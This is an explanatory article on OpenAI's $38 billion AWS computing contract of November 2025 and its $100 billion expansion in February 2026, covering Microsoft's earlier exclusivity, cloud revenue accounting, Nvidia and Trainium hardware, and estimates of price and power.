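# The $38 billion computing deal between OpenAI and Amazon

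## Cloud computing contracts and OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft before November 2025

On 3 November 2025 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, agreed to buy $38 billion of computing over seven years from Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computers in its data centers. In February 2026 the two companies added $100 billion over eight years, and Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI had been short of computing for years and AWS has the largest share of the cloud market, but for most of the six years before the 2025 contract, OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft, whose Azure cloud service competes with AWS, had ruled out such a deal.

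### What an AI developer rents

AI models need computing power for training, which builds a model from data, and for inference, which runs the finished model to answer users. Both repeat simple arithmetic an enormous number of times, which suits a GPU, a chip that does many calculations in parallel. Nvidia's GPUs train and run most large AI models.

A GPU is of little use without a server to hold it, a network that joins thousands of servers so they can work on one model, and a building with cooling and a great deal of electricity. AI developers now rely on large cloud companies for servers, databases and networking, among other things, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025). The developer rents all of this together. Because electricity limits how many chips a site can run, the industry measures data centers in gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts. Microsoft (2025) said on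 an earnings call in October that the planned size of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin was two gigawatts.

The parts of a data center last for very different lengths of time. According to the *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* in its 2025 annual report, Amazon spreads the cost of servers and networking equipment over five to six years, heavy equipment over ten to thirteen, and buildings over up to forty. Some of its electricity contracts run for twenty years. At the start of 2025, Amazon shortened the expected life of some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. Microsoft's spending of $34.9 billion in the quarter to September 2025 was split about evenly between short-lived equipment, mainly chips, and assets that it expects to earn money for 15 years or more.

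A cloud company spends heavily at the start and recovers the money slowly, so it wants a long commitment from a large customer before it builds. Even a seven-year contract covers only a fraction of the building's life, though it runs longer than the period over which Amazon writes off the servers inside.

### How a contract becomes revenue

Cloud customers can rent computers on demand and pay only for what they use, or they can reserve a fixed amount of capacity for a set term. They pay for reserved capacity even when it is idle, but they know it will be available. This matters to a developer planning to train a model on tens of thousands of GPUs, because that many may not be available on demand.

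Amazon books no revenue when a customer signs a contract. It books on-demand revenue when the customer uses the service, and revenue from a fixed quantity evenly over the term. If a customer reserved a cluster for seven years at $700 million, AWS would book about $100 million a year once the cluster was available, however much the customer used it. If the customer instead rented the same machines on demand for a month, AWS would book only that month's use.

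A customer that signs a contract commits to spend a stated sum over a stated period. The supplier reports the part of these commitments it has not yet earned as its backlog, or "remaining performance obligations" in accounting terms. Amazon's backlog, nearly all of it from AWS, stood at about $244 billion at the end of 2025, with an average of 4.1 years left to run. Amazon cautions that when it earns this revenue depends on how much customers use and how well Amazon performs, and that this can extend past the original end of the contract. OpenAI's $38 billion over seven years averages about $5.4 billion a year, but that average is not a reliable guide to the amount in any particular year.

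Long commitments also make it harder for the customer to leave. US Federal Trade Commission staff studied partnerships between large cloud companies and AI developers and found billions of dollars in cloud spending commitments in every one, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. Several partnerships also restricted the developer's dealings with other companies. OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft had both. Moving work to another company's specialized chips and services can also take a long time.

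### Microsoft's exclusive role, 2019 to 2024

OpenAI first ran its research on Amazon's cloud, AWS, where it got $50 million of computing for $10 million, according to an August 2016 Microsoft slide deck that GeekWire found among documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, complained to Musk that Amazon had become difficult over terms, and in November 2016 OpenAI announced Microsoft's Azure as its primary cloud. *Emails show Microsoft wasn't impressed by OpenAI's early work*, from Sherwood News, puts Microsoft's price at $10 million for $60 million of computing. The $50 million difference matches the donation Altman described.

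In August 2017 Altman asked Microsoft for much more computing, worth about $300 million at list prices, to train a system that could play the video game Dota 2. Microsoft refused, and OpenAI took the project to Google. Emails from those months show that Microsoft executives doubted OpenAI was near a breakthrough but also feared losing it to Amazon. Eric Horvitz, a senior Microsoft scientist, said the worst case would be for OpenAI to "ditch Azure for AWS" and then produce a big innovation there. The record is partial because Musk's side selected the exhibits GeekWire read, but more than one executive expressed the worry about Amazon.

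In July 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft would become its "exclusive cloud provider" and its preferred partner for selling its technology. According to GeekWire's documents, major decisions at OpenAI, including changes to the company's structure, needed the approval of investors who had contributed a majority of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85% of it. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, expected the real return to come from Azure revenue, because OpenAI's structure capped what investors could earn on their shares.

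Microsoft made a further investment of up to $2 billion in March 2021. It made a third in January 2023, two months after the launch of ChatGPT, which Fortune (2023) reported as $10 billion over several years. OpenAI (2023) again stated that Azure would be its only cloud, covering all its work "across our research, API and products". An API (application programming interface) lets other companies' software send requests to a model and receive the answers. Microsoft's commitments to OpenAI eventually reached $13 billion, of which it had paid $11.7 billion by the end of 2025, according to Game Industry Library's (2026) summary of Microsoft's quarterly filing.

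Under those terms, OpenAI could not have signed a large contract with AWS without Microsoft's agreement. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined the relationship in *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025). The law firm Macfarlanes quotes its conclusion that the computing arrangements gave Microsoft "a means to exert significant pressure on OpenAI". The CMA drew partly on the two companies' internal documents, so its conclusion is better evidence than an outsider's reading of the contract.

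### The right of first refusal, January to October 2025

On 21 January 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced that it had loosened the exclusivity and now held a right of first refusal on new capacity. OpenAI had to offer the business to Microsoft first and could go elsewhere only if Microsoft did not take it. Neowin, in *Microsoft and OpenAI announce key change to their multi-year partnership*, described this as an obligation to use Azure unless Microsoft could not supply what OpenAI needed. Microsoft also approved OpenAI's plans to build its own capacity, mainly for research and training, and OpenAI made a "new, large Azure commitment" whose size neither company gave. The API stayed on Azure alone, under a contract running through 2030.

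A right of first refusal is weaker than exclusivity, but it is still awkward for a competitor, which may spend months on a proposal only for Microsoft to take the work. Other clouds were not shut out entirely. The CMA recorded that Microsoft had granted OpenAI waivers, and in the summer of 2025 OpenAI arranged to run services on Google's cloud, as Foley (2026) recounts in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. Microsoft's contract therefore explains the lack of a large AWS deal before 2025 better than the lack of one from January to October 2025. The published terms do not explain why Google won business in that period and Amazon did not.

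On 5 August 2025 AWS (2025) began offering two OpenAI models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on Bedrock, its service where customers can use AI models from several developers. Both are open-weight models, meaning that anyone may download the numbers that make up the trained model and run it on their own machines, so AWS could host them without using OpenAI's API. CRN noted in *AWS CEO* that AWS had never before offered its customers an OpenAI model. This was the companies' first commercial link of the ChatGPT era, though they had a contract in 2016. The link was modest, because hosting the models did not make OpenAI a buyer of Amazon's computing. Microsoft and Google also added the same models at almost the same time, as AWSInsider reported in *AWS Jumps on OpenAI's gpt-oss Open-Weight AI Model Bandwagon* (2025).

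### The restructuring of October 2025

The right of first refusal ended because OpenAI needed to change its corporate form. It wanted to turn its profit-making arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that may earn profits for shareholders but also has a stated public purpose. A large financing led by the Japanese group SoftBank depended on completing the change by the end of the year. Under the 2019 terms, the change required Microsoft's approval, so Microsoft could ask for a lot in return.

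OpenAI and Microsoft closed the agreement on 28 October. OpenAI (2025) put Microsoft's holding at roughly 27% of the new corporation, worth about $135 billion. OpenAI contracted to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal.

Microsoft had its own reasons to give up that right, which was worth less to it while it lacked the capacity to serve more business. Hood told analysts the next day that "we have been short in Azure", and CIO Dive reported that she expected the shortage to last at least until the end of the fiscal year, in June 2026. OpenAI's plans were also outgrowing any single supplier. Axios noted in *What to know about OpenAI's new deal with Microsoft* (2025) that OpenAI had already committed to $1.4 trillion of infrastructure, far more than Microsoft would want on its balance sheet.

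OpenAI and Microsoft both gave the $250 billion figure and called it "incremental", meaning on top of earlier commitments. Microsoft's backlog of $392 billion at the end of September did not include it, as Hood said on the call. A quarter later, Foley reports, the backlog had reached $625 billion, with OpenAI accounting for 45%, or about $281 billion. That roughly matches the new commitment plus the remainder of the older ones. The contract therefore exists and Microsoft counts it in its accounts, but this does not show that OpenAI can pay. The Azure commitment was more than six times as large as the AWS contract in total, but the two can't be compared on an annual basis because OpenAI's announcement gave no period for the Azure spending.

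### What Microsoft kept

Microsoft lost its right of first refusal but kept several other rights. Most of these depended on whether OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI as capable as a human. Under the new terms, an independent panel of experts had to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI.

| Microsoft's right after 28 October 2025 | Duration |
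|---|---|
| OpenAI's API runs only on Azure | Until AGI |
| API products that OpenAI develops with other companies run only on Azure | No separate date announced |
| Use of OpenAI's models and products, except consumer hardware | Through 2032, including models built after AGI |
| Use of OpenAI's confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first |
| A share of OpenAI's revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI |

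The two companies described Microsoft's API exclusivity slightly differently. OpenAI wrote that it would last until AGI. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told investors a day later that it would last "until AGI or through 2030". CRN Asia reported in *Microsoft Q1 earnings* that Nadella did not expect AGI, as the contract defined it, to arrive "anytime soon". If he was right, the difference mattered little in 2025, because Microsoft could expect to keep its exclusivity for years under either version.

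OpenAI gained exceptions that let it sell API access to US national security agencies on any cloud, release open-weight models that met certain capability criteria, and serve "non-API products" from anywhere. It could also buy computing from any provider. OpenAI (2025) announced the AWS contract six days after the restructuring, for clusters that would both train new models and run ChatGPT. AWS could supply OpenAI with computers but could not sell its own customers access to OpenAI's main models through an API. OpenAI's October announcement did not define an API product, which became important in February 2026, when OpenAI and Amazon planned a new service together. The restriction on API sales lasted until Microsoft and OpenAI amended their agreement again in April.

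## The agreement of 3 November 2025

### The announced terms

OpenAI and AWS announced the terms jointly. OpenAI committed to spend $38 billion over seven years and would start using AWS's computers immediately. The companies aimed to deploy all the capacity before the end of 2026, and OpenAI could expand in 2027 and beyond. OpenAI would get "hundreds of thousands" of Nvidia GPUs and could expand to "tens of millions" of CPUs, the general-purpose processors in PCs, phones and ordinary servers.

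The companies wrote that the agreement "will have continued growth over the next seven years", which might mean that OpenAI's use would grow within the $38 billion or that its spending could exceed that sum. Axios' *OpenAI, Amazon strike 7-year, $38 billion deal* followed the second reading and gave the commitment as "at least" $38 billion. The end of 2026 was a target, and the companies announced no penalty for missing it.

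AWS was installing new machines for OpenAI. Dave Brown, an Amazon vice president, told CNBC that it was "completely separate capacity" and that OpenAI was already using some of it, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI signs $38 billion Amazon Web Services deal for Nvidia-powered cloud compute*. The data centers are in the United States, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI signs $38 billion deal to power AI tools* (2025).

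The November contract did not include Amazon's own AI chips or any Amazon investment in OpenAI. Both came with the expansion the companies announced in February 2026.

### What the companies did not disclose

The companies did not give the exact number of GPUs, the price of each, the sites or a payment schedule. They also did not explain what would happen if AWS delivered late or OpenAI wanted to leave early, or whether AWS would replace the chips as they aged. The contract runs for seven years, so if AWS installed everything by the end of 2026 and replaced nothing, OpenAI would still be renting the same chips in late 2032, after Amazon had written them off.

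Public filings have not filled these gaps. When Amazon (2026) reported the February expansion to US regulators, it covered the cloud arrangement in part of one sentence. It attached the agreement for its investment in OpenAI but not the cloud contract. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026).

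How firm the $38 billion commitment is depends on the contract's exit terms. *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), from AIStockWire, a newsletter that tracks computing contracts, lists $730 billion of contracts signed by OpenAI. For $688 billion of that, including the AWS deal, the newsletter could not find out whether OpenAI may cancel. More is known about the terms for Anthropic, a rival AI developer that has published its filings. Anthropic must pay Amazon a minimum sum whether or not it uses the computing, and can leave if Amazon commits a serious breach and does not fix it.

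OpenAI's contract may have similar terms, though its finance chief, Sarah Friar, has described a looser approach. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, Friar (2026) wrote that OpenAI builds in flexibility "across providers and hardware types" and commits capital in stages as demand appears. She was describing OpenAI's contracts in general and did not mention AWS.

### From chips to UltraServers

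The announcement named two Nvidia products, the GB200 and the GB300. Each is a "superchip", a module that joins two GPUs to one CPU. The GPUs do an AI model's arithmetic, while the CPU prepares data and assigns work to them. The GB200 uses GPUs from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The GB300 uses a later version, Blackwell Ultra, with 1.5 times the memory and up to 1.5 times the speed on 4-bit numbers, a compact format that is less precise but faster to process.

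An UltraServer is Amazon's name for a group of servers wired so closely that their AI chips work as one machine. AWS's *Amazon EC2 P6e UltraServers and P6 instances* gives the specifications of the GB200 version:

1. Two superchips make up a server with four GPUs.
2. Eighteen of these servers make up an UltraServer with 72 GPUs. NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection, joins every GPU to the others.
3. Amazon's own network joins many UltraServers into a cluster with tens of thousands of GPUs.

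A full UltraServer has 72 GPUs. AWS also rents a half-size version with 36, but a customer as large as OpenAI has little reason to use it. A full GB200 UltraServer has 13.4 terabytes of GPU memory, and the GB300 version has almost 20. If OpenAI rented 300,000 GPUs, it would have about 4,200 full UltraServers, enough to fill several clusters of the size AWS describes.

AWS made the GB300 version generally available on 2 December 2025, according to its announcement, *Amazon EC2 P6e-GB300 UltraServers accelerated by NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* (2025). That was a month after the deal, so any UltraServers OpenAI was already using in early November were probably GB200s, unless AWS gave OpenAI early access to GB300s.

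These racks pack so much computing into a small space that they need liquid cooling. CRN Asia's *AWS unleashes new Nvidia Blackwell-based servers for advanced AI tasks* describes them as the first liquid-cooled hardware that AWS had deployed at scale. AWS therefore had to fit out its buildings for liquid cooling as well as obtain the chips.

### Why the links between chips matter

Inside an UltraServer, each GPU can send 900 gigabytes of data per second to the others. Its connection to the outside network carries 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second, so the inside link is about 18 times faster.

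A large model does not fit on one GPU, so developers have to split the work of training it across many. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) describes one way to do this. Patel and Nishball, analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, trained a model the size of OpenAI's GPT-3 on 128 of Nvidia's older H100 GPUs. They ran four copies of the model, each on 32 GPUs and each learning from different text. They arranged each copy's layers in stages, like an assembly line, and divided each layer's arithmetic among four GPUs within its stage.

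The copies of the model have to combine their updates only once per round of training, so a slower link is enough. The four GPUs that share a layer must combine their partial results at every layer before any of them can continue, so a slow link would leave them idle much of the time. Developers therefore keep these GPUs within a group joined by NVLink. Such a group had eight GPUs in H100 servers and has 72 in an UltraServer.

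A larger group of GPUs does not speed up every model. Patel and Nishball split each layer four ways rather than eight, because eight slices would have been too thin to use each GPU efficiently. They expected the largest gains once developers designed models for the 72-GPU group.

Fast links also help with inference. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, would need a terabyte of memory if each took up one byte. Eight H100s with 80 gigabytes each have only 640 gigabytes, but the model would take up less than a tenth of an UltraServer's memory. The rest can hold the working data for many users' conversations at once.

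Many large models are also "mixtures of experts", in which each piece of text passes through only a few of the model's many specialized parts. The operator spreads these experts over dozens of GPUs, so at each layer with experts, the data for a piece of text has to travel to the GPUs that hold the right ones and back. According to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*, the rack serves such models well because it can keep all this traffic on NVLink.

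The close wiring also caused problems. In August 2025, less than three months before the deal, Patel and Nishball reported that nobody had yet completed a large training run on GB200 racks. The copper connections between the GPUs were unreliable even after long testing, and engineers lacked good tools for finding the faults. Patel and Nishball expected the software to improve considerably by the end of the year.

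AWS's *New Amazon EC2 P6e-GB200 UltraServers accelerated by NVIDIA Grace Blackwell GPUs* describes a partial remedy, a service that replaces a faulty server with a spare from the same UltraServer. A customer who keeps spares has fewer than 72 GPUs in use. Such faults disrupt inference less than training, because an operator can send users' requests to another rack, whereas one failure can halt a training run across thousands of GPUs. The first machines may therefore have been better suited to running ChatGPT than to training new models, though the companies planned to use the clusters for both.

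### Why agents need CPUs

OpenAI and AWS linked the CPUs to "agentic workloads". An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps and uses other software along the way. A coding agent, for example, might read files, change one, run the program's tests and try again if a test fails. The model runs on GPUs while it reads the files and decides what to change. The tests are ordinary software and run on CPUs.

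Each agent also needs a separate workspace, so its mistakes do not damage anything else. A company that runs a million agents at once needs a great many CPUs, even if each agent's CPU is idle while the model computes its next step. Training agents also takes CPUs, because the model learns by attempting the same kinds of tasks.

The meaning of "tens of millions of CPUs" is unclear. AWS normally sells processor capacity in virtual CPUs, each of which is a processor core or part of one, and a single chip can have dozens. A 72-GPU UltraServer contains 36 physical CPUs, which AWS counts as 2,592 virtual ones. By that count, 300,000 GPUs would already come with almost 11 million virtual CPUs. Even ten million physical CPUs, at $3,800 each, would use up the whole $38 billion and leave nothing for GPUs. The companies probably meant virtual CPUs, or an option that would cost extra.

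### What $38 billion buys

The announced figures allow a rough estimate of the price per GPU-hour. If 300,000 GPUs ran continuously for a year, they would provide about 2.6 billion GPU-hours. At the contract's average of $5.4 billion a year, each GPU-hour would cost $2.07. The table repeats the calculation for two other chip counts and compares the chips' estimated power draw with OpenAI's total computing capacity in 2025.

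| GPUs | Full UltraServers | Average price per GPU-hour | Power | Compared with OpenAI's 2025 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | about 2,800 | $3.10 | 0.37 GW | 20% |
| 300,000 | about 4,200 | $2.07 | 0.56 GW | 30% |
| 500,000 | about 6,900 | $1.24 | 0.94 GW | 49% |

All three prices are far below what AWS charges the public. In the summer of 2026, its *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* listed GB200 UltraServers at $10.58 per GPU-hour. The rate was the same in July 2025, judging by the rental costs in The Next Platform's *Sizing Up AWS “Blackwell” GPU Systems Against Prior GPUs And Trainiums*. At that price, $5.4 billion a year would pay for only about 59,000 GPUs. If OpenAI is getting hundreds of thousands, it must have a very large discount.

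Such a discount is plausible. The list price is for reservations of up to six months, and AWS charges much less for longer ones. For a server with eight Blackwell GPUs, it charged about $14.24 per GPU-hour on demand and $6.15 with a three-year commitment, according to Holori's *AWS p6-b200.48xlarge Price* (2026). OpenAI committed for seven years and bought on a scale that few other customers could match.

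The cost of owning the machines gives a better estimate of the lowest price AWS could charge. SemiAnalysis puts this cost at about $1.86 per GPU-hour for a very large cloud company, including the servers, power, space and cost of capital. At that price, $5.4 billion a year would pay for about 333,000 GPUs. So if AWS at least covers its costs, and "hundreds of thousands" means 200,000 or more, the contract pays for between 200,000 and 333,000 GPUs on average. The price would be between $1.86 and $3.10 per GPU-hour.

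Market prices at the time give an estimate in the same range. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* put the price of an H100 on a one-year contract at $1.70 per hour in October 2025. Patel and Nishball estimated that a GB200 costs about 1.6 times as much to own as an H100. If rental prices follow the same ratio, a GB200 would rent for about $2.72 per hour, and $5.4 billion a year would pay for about 228,000 GPUs.

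The upper limit of 333,000 is uncertain because cost estimates differ. Patel and Nishball put the upfront cost of a GB200 rack at about $3.9 million, including networking and storage. Wing VC, a venture capital firm, starts from $5.68 million in *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* and calculates a cost of $2.56 to $2.88 per GPU-hour if the owner sells 80% to 90% of the hours. If Wing VC is right, AWS would probably lose money even if it supplied only 300,000 GPUs. But AWS may keep the chips running longer than these estimates assume, which would lower the cost per hour. A total of 500,000 GPUs, which would mean a price of $1.24 per GPU-hour, still looks unlikely unless OpenAI spends more than $38 billion.

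The averages also hide several things:

- AWS could not deliver every chip on the first day. If it added them at a steady pace until the end of 2026, OpenAI would lose about seven months of use, and the price for 300,000 GPUs would rise from $2.07 to about $2.25.
- Some of the $38 billion may pay for storage, extra CPUs and other services. The GPUs would then cost less than the table suggests.
- OpenAI probably pays for idle hours too, so if it used 300,000 GPUs only 60% of the time, each useful hour would cost $3.44.
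- An hour on a GB200 will be worth less in 2032 than in 2026 if newer chips do the same work more cheaply. A flat price would then be a good deal early on and a poor one later.

The H100 contract price rose by almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026, to $2.35 an hour, and SemiAnalysis found on-demand GPUs of every type sold out. If OpenAI fixed its price in November, it bought near the bottom of the market.

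### How much power the chips need

SemiAnalysis estimates that each GPU in a GB200 rack draws about 1.87 kilowatts, including its share of the CPUs, networking and cooling. A rack of 72 therefore draws about 135 kilowatts, and 300,000 GPUs draw about 0.56 GW. The table uses the GB200 figure for every chip, so it will be somewhat inaccurate if many of OpenAI's chips are GB300s.

Friar put OpenAI's total computing capacity at 0.6 GW in 2024 and about 1.9 GW in 2025. At AWS, 300,000 GPUs would draw nearly as much power as OpenAI's entire 2024 capacity, which would clearly make AWS a major supplier. The comparison is rough, because Friar did not explain how OpenAI measures its capacity, and the 2025 total may already include the first AWS machines.

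### First reactions

Amazon's shares closed 4% higher on the day of the announcement, at a record $254, according to ETCentric's *OpenAI Sets $38 Billion AWS Deal for Training and Inference* (2025). They had been up 5% earlier in the day, a gain of nearly $140 billion in market value, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported. The 4% gain at the close was worth roughly $110 billion, almost three times what OpenAI had promised to pay over seven years.

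The contract's profits cannot explain a rise of that size. AWS earned $11.4 billion of operating income on $33 billion of sales in the quarter to September 2025, according to CRN's *AWS CEO On $38B OpenAI Deal, ChatGPT, Nvidia GPUs*. At the same margin, $38 billion of sales would produce about $13 billion of operating income. The contract's average of $5.4 billion a year was about 4% of AWS's annual sales at the time.

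Investors seem to have cared more about what the deal implied for AWS's position. AWS was growing by about 20% a year, compared with 40% for Microsoft's Azure and 34% for Google's cloud, and some investors feared it had fallen behind in AI. Reuters' *Analysis-Amazon's $38 billion OpenAI deal* (2025) called the contract a major endorsement after AWS lost market share and suffered an outage that disrupted large parts of the internet. General enthusiasm for AI may have helped too. An index of the seven largest technology companies rose 1.2% that day while more than 300 companies in the S&P 500 fell, according to Bloomberg's *‘Mag Seven’ Surge as Amazon’s Deal Fuels AI Wagers* (2025).

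AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, presented the deal much as the investors did, calling it a "powerful reminder" of why organizations trust AWS with demanding work. Altman spoke mainly of supply, saying that advanced AI needed "massive, reliable compute" and that AWS would strengthen a broad group of suppliers. The Associated Press was more doubtful, pointing out that OpenAI made no profit and could not yet afford all the infrastructure it had ordered.

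### Why Nvidia's chips and not Amazon's

Amazon designs its own AI chips, called Trainium, but the November contract was for Nvidia's. Constellation Research's *OpenAI inks $38 billion deal with AWS, starts renting GPUs immediately* described OpenAI as "more of a Nvidia shop" and contrasted it with Anthropic, which was using the Trainium2 chip at AWS. A developer with software written for Nvidia's GPUs has to adapt it before using another chip, and OpenAI wanted capacity immediately.

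Trainium2 did not have a clear price advantage either. The Next Platform compared what AWS charged for 90 days of each chip, per unit of theoretical peak speed. On 8-bit numbers, Trainium2 cost $3.72 per unit and a GB200 UltraServer $4.57, so Trainium2 was about 19% cheaper. But the GB200 can also work with 4-bit numbers, which Trainium2 does not support. This doubles the GB200's speed and halves its cost per unit to about $2.29. The GB200 was therefore cheaper only for models that could tolerate the lower precision. OpenAI was not paying list prices, so the comparison may have been different for it.

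The choice of Nvidia chips made the deal less of a success for Amazon than its share price suggested. Patel and Nishball estimate that the servers account for $3.1 million of the $3.9 million upfront cost of a GB200 rack, and much of that money goes to Nvidia. Amazon would keep more of the revenue if customers rented chips it designed itself.

An order from OpenAI would also have been a more independent endorsement of Trainium than Anthropic's order, since Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic. Constellation Research wondered whether OpenAI would eventually use Amazon's chips too. Less than four months later, OpenAI agreed to take two gigawatts of Trainium capacity.

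## The expansion of February 2026 and Amazon's Trainium chips

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI and Amazon expanded their contract by $100 billion over eight years, which brought the total to $138 billion. OpenAI also committed to use about two gigawatts of Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip, which the November contract did not include. Amazon announced the expansion in the same statement as its plan to invest $50 billion in OpenAI.

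The expansion made AWS a much larger supplier to OpenAI. OpenAI's $250 billion Azure commitment was now less than twice the size of its AWS contract. Two gigawatts is slightly more than all the computing capacity OpenAI had in 2025, which Friar put at about 1.9 GW.

### What $100 billion buys per gigawatt

The $100 billion includes the Trainium capacity, but Amazon did not say in its announcement how much of the total that capacity accounts for. The rest could pay for more Nvidia GPUs, CPUs, storage or other AWS services.

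The $100 billion commitment averages $12.5 billion a year over eight years. The November contract adds about $5.4 billion a year, so OpenAI would pay an average of about $17.9 billion a year while both contracts run. The early payments will probably be smaller, because the Trainium capacity "begins ramping in 2027" (Amazon, 2026).

If OpenAI spent the entire $100 billion on Trainium and had two gigawatts for all eight years, it would pay $6.25 billion per gigawatt-year (one gigawatt for one year). But it will not have two gigawatts from the start. If capacity grew steadily to two gigawatts over the first two years, the same spending would buy 14 gigawatt-years instead of 16, at about $7.1 billion each.

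| Share of the $100 billion spent on Trainium | Cost per gigawatt-year with 2 GW throughout | Cost per gigawatt-year with two years of growth |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $6.25 billion | $7.1 billion |
| 75% | $4.7 billion | $5.4 billion |
| 50% | $3.1 billion | $3.6 billion |

A slower start would raise all of these figures. They also depend on whether Amazon includes the power for cooling when it counts gigawatts.

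Most of OpenAI's $100 billion may be for Trainium, judging by Amazon's total commitments for the chips. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors in April that customers had committed more than $225 billion to Trainium, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Anthropic had just promised to spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years, much of it on Trainium. If Anthropic accounts for $100 billion to $150 billion of the total and smaller customers for little, most of the rest would be OpenAI's. This is only a rough inference, because Anthropic's older contracts may also be in the total.

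Under the November contract, OpenAI would be paying an estimated $8.7 billion to $14.5 billion per gigawatt-year for Nvidia's chips, assuming 200,000 to 333,000 GPUs. Trainium therefore looks cheaper per gigawatt, even if the whole $100 billion goes to it. It may not be cheaper per answer or per training run, because that also depends on how much computing each chip does per unit of electricity.

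### What Trainium3 offers

OpenAI's commitment covers Trainium3 chips, which began shipping at the start of 2026, and Trainium4 chips, which are due in 2027. The table compares a full Trainium3 UltraServer with a full Nvidia GB300 UltraServer, using the makers' commonly quoted peak ratings, rounded. A petaflop is a million billion calculations per second.

| | Trainium3 UltraServer | GB300 UltraServer |
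|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 144 | 72 |
| Peak speed on 8-bit numbers | 360 petaflops | 360 petaflops |
| Peak speed on 4-bit numbers | 360 petaflops | 1,080 petaflops |
| Memory on the AI chips | 21 terabytes | 20 terabytes |
| Memory bandwidth | 700 terabytes per second | 580 terabytes per second |

A single Trainium3 chip is much weaker than a single GB300 GPU, so Amazon compensates by linking twice as many. It connects them with NeuronLink, its counterpart to Nvidia's NVLink. The two systems are about equal in 8-bit computing speed and memory capacity. The GB300 system is three times as fast on 4-bit numbers, because Trainium3 supports that format but gains no speed from it. The Trainium3 system has about 20% more memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chips can read their own memory.

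Bandwidth matters most when a model is writing an answer. *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (Dotson, 2026) describes two phases of inference, prefill and decode. During prefill, the chips process the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. During decode, they produce the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and they have to read the model's parameters from memory again for every token.

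Amazon's own model Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion of them for each token, according to Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026), in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*. At one byte per parameter, the chips read 55 gigabytes of parameters to produce one token. Dotson gives Ergo's speed on Trainium3 as 400 tokens per second. If that is the speed of one user's answer, the chips read 22 terabytes per second. A single Trainium3 can read about 4.9 terabytes per second, so at least five chips would have to share the work. The real number may differ, since Amazon may store the parameters more compactly or have the model guess several tokens at a time.

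On 1 December 2026 AWS introduced Trainium3SR, a system that speeds up the second phase, decode. It runs prefill on Trainium3 and decode on a new chip with built-in memory, so the data hardly has to travel. Ergo reaches up to 2,200 tokens per second on the system. Amazon had named only Trainium3 and Trainium4 in February, so OpenAI's commitment may not extend to Trainium3SR.

### What Amazon promises for Trainium4

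Amazon raised its targets for Trainium4 during 2026. In December 2025 it aimed for six times Trainium3's computing speed and four times its memory bandwidth. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* that a year later AWS's Matt Garman promised ten times the speed on 4-bit numbers, five times the bandwidth, and twice the memory and power efficiency. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 adds in *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026) that the bandwidth between chips will double and that up to 1,152 chips will work as one system, eight times as many as with Trainium3. It credits part of the improvement to AI agents, which ran hundreds of power-saving experiments in parallel and made one important training circuit 30% more efficient in under a week, a job that used to take months.

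The tenfold gain is less dramatic than it sounds because Trainium3 is weakest at 4-bit arithmetic. Ten times its 4-bit speed would be about 25 petaflops per chip, compared with 15 for Nvidia's GB300 GPU. But Trainium4 will compete with Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, which AWS already rents out and which Garman put at two and a half times the GB300's inference performance.

For OpenAI, the power figure may matter more than the speed. If Garman meant that Trainium4 does twice as much 4-bit work per watt as Trainium3, then a Trainium4 chip that does ten times the work draws five times the power. Two gigawatts would power a fifth as many Trainium4 chips as Trainium3 chips, but together they would do twice as much work. The amount of computing OpenAI gets for its money therefore depends heavily on the mix of the two generations, which Amazon did not give in February.

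Four bits can represent only 16 values, so storing a model's parameters this way means rounding them, which can make the model's answers worse. *AWS Trainium4 delivers the full value of 4-bit AI* (Diamant, 2026) describes an encoding method, built into the chip, that reaches 98% of the theoretical limit on precision. Diamant is Trainium's chief architect, so outside engineers will have to check the result once they can rent the chip.

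### Moving models from Nvidia's software to Amazon's

Developers program Nvidia's GPUs through CUDA, a software platform that Nvidia and its customers have built up over almost two decades. Trainium does not run CUDA programs. To move a model across, OpenAI's engineers would have to go through roughly these steps:

1. Get the model's code to run. Most developers write models with PyTorch, a free programming library, and every PyTorch operation the model uses needs a version for Trainium.
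2. Rewrite the kernels, which are small programs that engineers tune by hand for one kind of chip. A GPU spreads its work over thousands of parallel threads, whereas Trainium's design starts from tiles, or blocks of numbers, so a fast kernel for one can look quite different on the other.
3. Decide again how to divide the model, since the groups of linked chips have a different size and the links have different speeds.
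4. Compare the outputs. Two chips can round numbers differently, and in a long training run small errors may build up.
5. Measure the speed, find what is holding it back and repeat.

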